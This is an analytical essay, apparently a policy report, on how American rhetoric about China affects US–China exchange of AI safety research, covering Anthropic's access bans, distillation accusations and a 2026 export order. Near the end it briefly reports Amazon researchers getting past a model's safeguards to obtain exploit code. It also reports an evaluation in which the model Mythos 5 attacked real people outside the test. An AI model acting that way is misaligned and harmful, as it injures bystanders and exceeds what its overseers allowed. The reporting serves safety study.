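# How American and Allied Rhetoric About China Affects the Exchange of AI Safety Research

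## The channels for sharing safety research, and how words could affect them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through faults in the systems themselves. Scientists in the United States, allied countries and China share some of this work through conferences, joint papers, private dialogues and occasional talks between governments. Meanwhile, American politicians and company heads have described China as the opponent in a contest over AI. Several Chinese and Western writers believe this language damages the exchange. Others think the rivalry would exist whatever people called it. Some of the hostile talk may even have encouraged contact. Eight episodes between 2023 and 2026, including American companies' restrictions on Chinese users and a fall in joint US-Chinese papers, give some evidence on the question.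 Interpreting them requires knowing what safety researchers exchange, how they exchange it, and how political rhetoric in Washington might affect researchers in Beijing.

### What safety researchers can share

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. In a well-known method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people preferred. Evaluation research is work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities (helping with a biological weapon, for example), unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards.

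Much safety research crosses borders as published papers. Test methods also cross as software, such as the testing platforms Inspect, from the British government's safety institute, and Moonshot, from a Singaporean foundation. Incident reports are harder to share. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and countries that wanted to exchange private reports would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who may see them. Students, visitors and employees also carry knowledge across borders that nobody has written down.

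Sharing safety research carries risks that differ by subject. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the other side a chance to plant a hidden weakness. Training with human feedback, for example, makes models more useful as well as safer. They judge cooperation easier in two areas, which are methods for verifying another party's claims about its AI systems and common protocols, such as a format for company safety plans. Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder. For example, testing whether a model can help build a chemical weapon involves information that any government would guard. The absence of joint US-Chinese tests is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rhetoric, because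 caution about secrets would prevent such tests even in a friendlier climate.

### The kinds of channel

A channel is any regular route by which researchers in the two countries share safety work. Official dialogue, or track 1, means talks between governments, such as those the American and Chinese governments held on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial dialogue, or track 2, brings together scholars, former officials and company staff, who do not speak for governments and so can discuss ideas without committing anyone to them. Unofficial talks that serving officials also attend are usually called track 1.5. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023, are unofficial.

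Other channels are not formally diplomatic, and the largest of these are conferences and journals. Companies from one side have also run laboratories on the other. The best-known is Microsoft's research institute in Beijing, which has operated since 1998. Government testing bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could in principle work with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese scientists and policy experts launched CnAISDA in February 2025, with government support, as China's counterpart to the safety institutes abroad.

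Politics affects some of these channels more than others. Bucknall and colleagues found significant academic cooperation between the two countries, some between companies and much less between governments. An academic may want a Chinese co-author for their expertise, and a company may want its products to work in both markets. Neither has to wait for relations to improve. If hostile language does harm, the harm might appear first in channels that involve officials.

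### Words, rules and the general state of relations

Adversarial framing is public language that presents China, its government or its AI companies as an opponent whom the United States must beat or keep behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, who ran a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War" the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. That March, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this alongside similar phrases from Google and Vice President Vance. Some of the speakers are safety-branded actors, meaning companies, institutes or official bodies that present AI safety as central to their purpose. One is Anthropic,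 whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily.

Criticism alone does not meet the definition. A laboratory can publish a Chinese model's poor score on a safety test without adding the framing, but an official adds it by citing that score as a reason to keep Chinese models out of world markets.

Most of this talk has a domestic audience. *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the Americans who most often invoked competition to spur others to action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where speakers argued against strict regulation by pointing to China's. Any effect such statements have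 on researchers in China is mostly incidental.

Binding rules affect that researcher more directly. Before working with a Chinese laboratory, an American academic may have to check whether the partner is on a sanctions list and whether the subject falls under export controls. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that two official decisions hinder cooperation: the international network of AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out, and the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. Beijing has also told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). People who stay at home for that reason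 would do so even if American rhetoric were politer.

The general state of relations, including tensions over Taiwan, tariffs and the trade balance, affects both the rhetoric and the rules. When relations are bad, a scientist can lose a visa or a travel grant even if no one has mentioned AI.

Rhetoric, rules and relations usually worsen together, which is the main reason their effects are hard to tell apart. But they sometimes change separately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the second Trump administration kept talking about winning while it repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. Periods like that are better evidence of each factor's effect than periods in which everything tightened at once.

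### How hostile words could narrow the exchange

The simplest way rhetoric could reduce sharing is through a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful contact because they expect trouble from it. When Senator Bernie Sanders sat on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer. A junior researcher might conclude that such contact is risky. But the panel took place, and the episode does not show that anyone cancelled another. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues more generally in *Beyond the AI Race* that race language makes sharing information politically sensitive, and that whoever proposes cooperation appears to be conceding an advantage. Xiao offers no count of lost contacts.

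A Chinese ministry or scientific association offended by American rhetoric could also retaliate by telling its members to avoid an American conference. The better-documented cases of retaliation, though, have been responses to rules rather than rhetoric. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's escalating response as a snowball, and the Chinese boycott of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026 followed a sanctions clause.

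Rhetoric may matter more indirectly, by making restrictions easier to pass. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, a rule that blocks contact may exist because of years of adversarial talk, and an analyst who attributes the whole loss to the rule has missed the earlier cause. But invoking China need not lead to a ban on scientific contact, since people have done it to support opposite policies. The Biden administration did so to justify chip controls, and opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing did so to argue against regulation.

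The last way is the most damaging to safety work in particular. If Americans say that AI must be safe and also that China must lose, Chinese listeners may conclude that safety is a pretext for holding their country back. Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose opening line declares a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there remarked that the plan made things very hard for those in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but the speaker was in a position to know, and attendance lists would not show the loss it describes. Two delegations could also misunderstand each other about "safety" without any ill will. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared official texts from 2023 to 2025 and found that American documents treat AI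 as a system to optimise, while Chinese ones treat it as social and technical infrastructure under the state's care.

### How they could widen it

Alarm can create a demand for talks, because people who believe that two powers are racing towards a dangerous technology have a reason to want guardrails. The Cold War offers precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. American officials could do this without thinking better of Moscow because, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. In November 2024, two years after Washington imposed sweeping chip controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the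 decision to use nuclear weapons. These examples show that exchange can survive hostility, but not that hostile language brought it about, since the danger itself was reason enough.

A hawkish reputation can also protect the person who makes contact. Richard Nixon's long record of anti-communism shielded him from charges of softness when he visited Beijing in 1972. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may be a current example. After the Sanders panel, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were weighing official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them. His hawkish stance may have provided political cover, but his existing role in economic negotiations with Beijing could explain the choice equally well.

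Each of these mechanisms should leave signs of its own, though other causes can leave the same ones.

| Mechanism | What one would expect to see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual caution | Researchers decline lawful invitations when no rule has changed, and say in private that they fear trouble | Visa delays, lack of funds, lawyers who overread an old rule |
| Retaliation | A Chinese body tells members to stay away and cites a statement | A sanction or export control from the same weeks |
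| Easier restrictions | Lawmakers invoke the race when they pass a rule, and contact falls once the rule applies | Evidence of espionage that would have led to the rule anyway |
| Safety as pretext | Chinese scientists reject an American proposal and accept a similar one from a third country | Real disagreement about what safety means |
| Demand for talks | Those who ask for a dialogue give the race as their reason | A serious incident, or a leap in what models can do |
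| Political cover | Hawks open talks and escape the attacks that others suffer | The official's post includes relations with China |

There may also be no effect at all. Many scientists pay little attention to speeches.

### Does talk of a race create the race?

The oldest version of the worry concerns the race narrative, the account of AI development as a contest that one country must win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of this narrative from those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also wrote that the narrative reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the field.

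Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 manuscript that became a book chapter the next year, arguing that the story of the two countries racing for supremacy "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". A race requires both sides to be trying to win. On this view, the competition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, is mainly between American companies, while Chinese policy concentrates on spreading useful AI through the economy. The danger is that if Americans believe the story anyway, Washington will act as though Beijing were racing, and Beijing will see the controls and the spending and decide that it has to race too, which would make the story true. Rendall and colleagues accept this reasoning and add that a real race would make it much harder for the two countries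 to cooperate on safety research.

Defenders of the race narrative reply, first, that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. The political scientist Graham Allison sees AI at the front of an exceptionally fierce contest between a rising and a ruling power, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes an AGI race that is likely to intensify amid wider strategic competition between the United States and China. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concede in The Wire China that competition is inevitable for now. The second reply, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes as more common among advocates of racing, is that China would race whatever the United States did, so restraint in rhetoric or action would achieve nothing.

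The dispute depends on what China would have done if Americans had spoken differently, which nobody can observe. Evidence about China's present aims helps only in part, because a government that is not racing now could still start later. The critics' case also comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the chapter and co-wrote the 2018 paper, the Wire China essay, and the research behind the Transformer article. Others hold similar views, among them Xiao in Beijing and the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, but most of them reason from policy documents and incentives. They have not tracked what happened to any channel.

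We don't need to settle whether the AI race with China is real to study how rhetoric affects the exchange of safety research. Careless language can prevent a few meetings even if the rivalry is real, and talk of a fictional race could leave conference attendance unchanged.

### Measuring a change, and finding its cause

Six signs of exchange can be counted or checked: meetings held, who attends them, who signs the resulting statements, papers that Chinese researchers submit to Western conferences, papers written jointly, and tests run jointly. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties state a shared view and then act separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. A joint test counts for more than a signed statement because it is collaboration and requires each side to show the other something, whereas signing is coordination and requires little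 of the signers.

The channels also respond at different speeds. Submissions can collapse within weeks of a quarrel, but a joint paper usually reports work that began well before the year it appears, so a speech in March cannot explain a drop in joint papers published that spring. Joint safety papers are also few to begin with, since most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. A count of meetings can also mislead, because the end of the official dialogue may lead to more unofficial ones.

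Even a clear change after a speech may have another cause. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and on the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that startled American developers. Wang's advertisement about the "AI War" ran the next morning. If fewer Chinese visitors came to American laboratories that spring, the cause could have been the rhetoric, the change of government or the shock of R1, which would also help to explain why the rhetoric grew harsher. The same problem arose in 2026. On 30 April, shortly before a summit between the two countries' leaders, American regulators tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested sharply (Zhang 2026). Causation can also run the other way, when a dialogue fails for unrelated reasons and officials then turn hostile.

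Some kinds of evidence can explain a withdrawal better than a sequence of dates. People sometimes state their reasons at the time, in a resignation letter or a boycott notice. If Chinese scientists withdrew from American partners but kept their European ones, the cause is more likely to be specific to the United States, though it could still be a rule rather than rhetoric. Reversals are the most informative. If an organisation withdraws a rule and Chinese participants return while the surrounding rhetoric stays the same, the rule probably kept them away.

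## AI companies' access bans, distillation accusations and a researcher's resignation

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave an interview to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and doubted that the two governments would achieve much together on AI safety. As he understood it, American officials had already tried to discuss the subject and found little interest on the Chinese side. He was more hopeful about scientists. He said Anthropic had "no beef with talented researchers and engineers", wherever they worked, and that any cooperation would probably come through track 2 contact between researchers. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

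The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had noticed how much Mandarin was spoken at NeurIPS poster sessions, and asked what Amodei would say to Chinese nationals who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei answered that his objection was to authoritarian government and that Anthropic welcomed talent from anywhere. Later that year, an Anthropic researcher resigned, partly over the company's language about China.

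### The ownership ban

Anthropic's terms of service already barred use of its Claude models from China, but Chinese companies still got access through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled from a barred region, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That description fits the ownership rule better than access in general, since OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted.

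The company gave security reasons. It said Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that firms under Chinese control would find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. It also warned that a subsidiary abroad could use Claude to build products that might eventually serve the military or the intelligence services, or to improve Chinese models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and then compete with American and allied firms. This last reason is at least partly commercial.

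In explaining this, Anthropic wrote of "adversarial nations like China", the phrase people remembered, and said that responsible companies should make sure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". It could have used neutral terms and pointed to legal compulsion in certain countries.

The rule covers the sale of a service, so it does not stop Anthropic's scientists from reading Chinese papers, speaking at conferences in Shanghai or writing with Chinese co-authors. But a researcher at a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, can no longer lawfully run safety tests on Claude. Researchers in China already could not, unless Anthropic made an exception. Western researchers can test Chinese models much more easily, because several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By early 2025, Anthropic had run its own national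 security tests on DeepSeek's models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they did worse than almost any other model the company had tested and had no blocks at all against producing information about biological weapons. A Chinese laboratory would have had to break Anthropic's terms to run a comparable test on Claude.

### Yao Shunyu's resignation

Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024 after a postdoc at Berkeley, just as work began on the model that became Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yao resigned on 19 September 2025, fifteen days after the ownership rule was announced, and started at Google DeepMind on 29 September. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of the decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", and singled out the recent announcement that had called China an adversarial nation. Yao wrote that the other 60% was more complicated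 and mostly involved internal information that Yao could not disclose.

This is unusually good evidence because someone with first-hand knowledge gave a reason within weeks and said it made up 40% of the case for leaving. Yao objected to the language and did not mention the sales rule as such. It is unclear whether the language was decisive. Yao wrote of seeing no way to stay, and may have stayed if not for the language, but the undisclosed 60% may also have been enough by itself.

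The resignation is much weaker evidence of lost research exchange. Yao moved from one Western laboratory to another, and the post describes work on the capabilities of frontier models and does not mention alignment or evaluation research. Yao also remarked that people doing core research at such laboratories no longer write papers, a barrier to sharing that would exist whatever companies said about China. Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the phrase about adversarial nations. If that is right, the company's announcements are a poor guide to how its scientists would treat a Chinese colleague at a conference.

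The loss may be larger among people who read the announcement and then never applied to Anthropic, or never answered an email from someone there, though no resignation post would record their decisions.

### Davos and the distillation accusations

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei attacked the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was trying to influence the US government, and his language grew harsher as it loosened the export rule. There was no known fall in scientific contact in those weeks, but nobody was measuring it, and the period was short.

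Anthropic made its next accusation a month later, on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers had bought access from proxy services that resell Claude and spread the traffic over many accounts, so when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

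Anthropic said that it had attributed each campaign to a particular developer with high confidence. It matched IP addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, examined request metadata, and in some cases had confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which at that volume is useful mainly as training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

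The post describes this evidence without publishing the underlying logs, so outsiders have been unable to verify much of it. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusation. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and Fortune (2026) described the dispute as being about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic's case rests more on the false accounts and the breach of its terms than on the technique.

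Anthropic gave fuller security reasons than it had the previous September. It said that a model distilled without permission is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It warned that foreign developers could pass the model's abilities on to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies, and that if they released the model openly, no government could control where it went. It also argued that distillation lets Chinese developers close a gap that export controls are meant to preserve, and that their progress then makes the controls look useless.

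In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, reported by Euronext, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese developers. It also reported that, in Anthropic's own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either.

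| Developer | Exchanges counted in the February post | Exchanges counted in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
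| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count; bought transcripts from resellers |

The periods differ too much for a ranking, but distillation continued after Anthropic exposed it in February. By September the American government was making the same accusation. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

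### How people in China reacted

ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* collected Chinese commentary from the days after the February post. Commentators repeatedly called Anthropic "the thief crying thief" because, in their view, it had trained its models on material scraped from the internet without permission and was now complaining that others had copied it. The business site 36Kr noted that on the day of the post, the Pentagon had summoned Anthropic to demand that it drop restrictions on military use of Claude. 36Kr interpreted the post as a lobbying document that invoked China to help win a contract dispute. Anthropic's accusation also revived resentment over the ownership ban.

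Some of the commentary was more generous. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the news site Guancha, argued that Amodei's basic worry was about powerful AI in anyone's hands. The columnist saw consistency in Anthropic's decisions to accuse Chinese developers of distillation and to refuse the American military unrestricted use. The column said Anthropic had joined in America's story of technological competition, but without starting from hostility to any nation. The columnist evidently recognized this framing and still credited Amodei with a real concern about safety. This counts against the idea that such language makes every safety argument look like a pretext, though one column cannot show how widely its readers agreed.

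Another complaint, about privacy, has more bearing on research. Anthropic had written that request metadata let it trace the DeepSeek accounts "to specific researchers at the lab", and that metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff. A different Guancha column, Guanxin, concluded that users of a closed model have no privacy protection, since the company can watch, judge and punish them in the name of security. ChinaTalk found the argument a little presumptuous. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can see just as much of what its customers do, and only users who run the model on their own machines avoid this.

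The September report gives more grounds for this worry. In it, Anthropic described the work of individual users it had investigated, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi, when Moonshot had secretly forwarded their request to Claude. In the section on biology, Anthropic wrote that researchers sometimes disclose secrets by accident, and that what a company learns this way can support policy action or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. RTÉ reported that some people in China reach American chatbots through virtual private networks. Although Anthropic withheld the names of the users it described, a safety researcher in China who has tested Claude through such a network now has a reason not to mention it to Americans.

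Giving up contact would be a chilling effect in the strict sense only if the contact were lawful. Testing Claude from China breaks Anthropic's terms, but discussing a paper with one of its scientists does not. The commentary shows that people were afraid to test Claude from China, but we don't know whether anyone gave up discussing papers with Anthropic's scientists.

Chinese officials replied mainly to the American government. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry denied the charge but said in the same statement that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. The commerce ministry was harsher. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote it as promising countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. The ministry took no action over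 the accusation itself. AI governance was still expected to be on the agenda for talks between Trump and Xi later that month.

Business resentment is different from scientific withdrawal. After the Alibaba letter in June, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, accused Anthropic in an interview of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian also said that innovation needs openness and collaboration, but he did not mention any collaboration that had ended.

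### What changed for researchers

The documented burdens came from measures against fraud. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education and for security research, because distillers had exploited those routes most often. Genuine applicants, including students and outside testers with no connection to China, had to pass the same checks. By September the company could also demand proof of identity from users whose accounts appeared to operate from China, Russia or Iran, and ban those who did not provide it.

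Claude also summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. But the summaries are also less useful for some safety evaluations, in which researchers read a model's reasoning to check whether it matches what the model then does. Anthropic had security reasons for the change, which affects researchers in London as much as those in Beijing.

In its September report, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses. Anthropic does not separate China from other countries in that figure or say that any of the work concerned AI safety. The findings suggest that a region ban broad enough to stop a weapons programme will also stop many scientists doing harmless work. Anthropic says the two can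 be hard to tell apart. Its biological filter blocked little of the work on two toxin projects, because the company had designed it to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were working on novel compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's language about Chinese developers resembles Anthropic's. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled. That June it warned that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was helping Beijing establish Chinese AI systems in developing countries before Western rivals could. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

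By contrast, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for the United States and China to work together on safety. But his company's position on distillation is hard to distinguish from the other companies'. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all raised the problem in February 2026.

No public record shows whether the company with the most conciliatory chief also has the most contact with Chinese scientists. The companies do not publish lists of their meetings with Chinese researchers or of the visits they declined. As Yao observed, much of their core research is also never published, so outsiders cannot count its co-authors. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Google is older and far larger than Anthropic and works in many more fields, so one would expect it to have more Chinese collaborators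 even if Hassabis talked exactly as Amodei does.

Yao's move to Google DeepMind fits the idea that tone affects where people choose to work, but Yao did not give Hassabis's views as a reason. Yao did mention wanting to see how a second laboratory worked, which would also explain the move. The people at OpenAI known to be uneasy about the company's language on China are anonymous, so nobody can trace what they did next.

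Open-weight models matter to exchange because researchers can test them without the developer's permission. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, and Anthropic did not. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei denies having ever sought a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield the company from competition but said this had never been his aim. If Washington had banned Chinese open models, American safety researchers might have lost their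 easiest way of studying Chinese AI. Anthropic's stated position on open models was therefore more favourable to exchange than its reputation in Beijing would suggest.

### The June 2026 order and outside safety testing

The American government made the sharpest cut in access, apparently for reasons that had little to do with China. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time,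 it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

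For those eighteen days, the same restriction applied to a British government tester, a Chinese doctoral student in California and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that such controls can cover "deemed exports", where a foreign employee or contractor uses the model inside an American organisation, even through software that sends it requests. An American safety group with foreign staff would have had to keep them away from the model or stop using it. Researchers of many nationalities had just helped test these safeguards. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute, the American government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them.

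Testing recovered quickly. During one of the British institute's cyber evaluations of Mythos 5 in July, the model attempted to attack real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published that October, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also reported similar problems in models from other developers. Any laboratory training such systems, including Chinese ones, could use these findings, which exist because a foreign institute had access to the model.

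After the order, Anthropic promised the American government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Britain's position became less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, though comparable American organisations received early access, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials feared only Washington would review the safety of frontier models. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, called the omission a worrying precedent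 and said that the British institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that the institute had not received pre-release access to an Anthropic model, for the second time within a month. This time the White House was openly involved. It wanted American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British reviewers did, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that the institute would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

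Experts quoted by Chen and Li cited the Mythos 5.1 episode as an early sign that mistrust was damaging safety evaluation. They had a point, but the institute that lost access belonged to a close American ally that nobody in Washington calls an adversary. If such an institute can go without access to two models in a month, gentler rhetoric about China would probably not be enough to get a Chinese institute access to Claude before release.

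## Anthropic's argument that an American lead helps safety talks

Anthropic argued in its policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) that holding Chinese AI developers back would make it easier to talk to China about safety. It published the paper on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing and, as The Decoder pointed out in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Congress was debating chip exports. If Anthropic is right, the policies it advocates would improve contact with China in the long run, even if its language causes offence.

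### The two scenarios

Both scenarios assume that by 2028 AI will amount to what Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. Democracies set the norms for AI, and much of the world economy runs on American systems. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing puts them to use faster in its economy and its army, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through lower-cost markets, and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

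Anthropic asked Washington to do three things. The first was to stop Chinese developers from getting American computing power through smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The second was to act against distillation, possibly with a law declaring it illegal, and the third was to promote exports of American AI. The argument depends mostly on chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. At the time of writing, it said American models were "at least several months" ahead.

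Anthropic's language is adversarial, with some qualifications. It describes the possibility of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as among the greatest threats to a good outcome, but says that its concern is with the Party and that it respects the Chinese people. It also objects to the word "race" because the contest has no finish line, though it uses the word several times itself.

### The argument about engagement

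Anthropic scattered its remarks on safety dialogue through the paper, and the one passage devoted to the subject runs to about a hundred words. Put together, the remarks make an argument in four steps:

1. When American and Chinese developers are neck and neck, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.
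2. A lead of 12 to 24 months would ease that pressure.
3. A lead would also give the United States influence over safety practice in China, and leverage with Beijing on AI governance.
4. Policies that secure the lead therefore improve the prospects for engagement on safety, which Anthropic supports "when possible".

Anthropic wrote that the prospects for safety talks are "best" when the United States has a large advantage, which allows for some useful talks without one. Anthropic also conflated talks with scientists and talks with officials, since it supports dialogue with "AI experts in China" but expects the lead to give leverage over the Chinese government. A scientist in Shanghai who wants to discuss an alignment paper does not need to be pressured into it. If a lead helps anywhere, it should help most in official talks, where each side wants something from the other.

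### Why a close race might be dangerous

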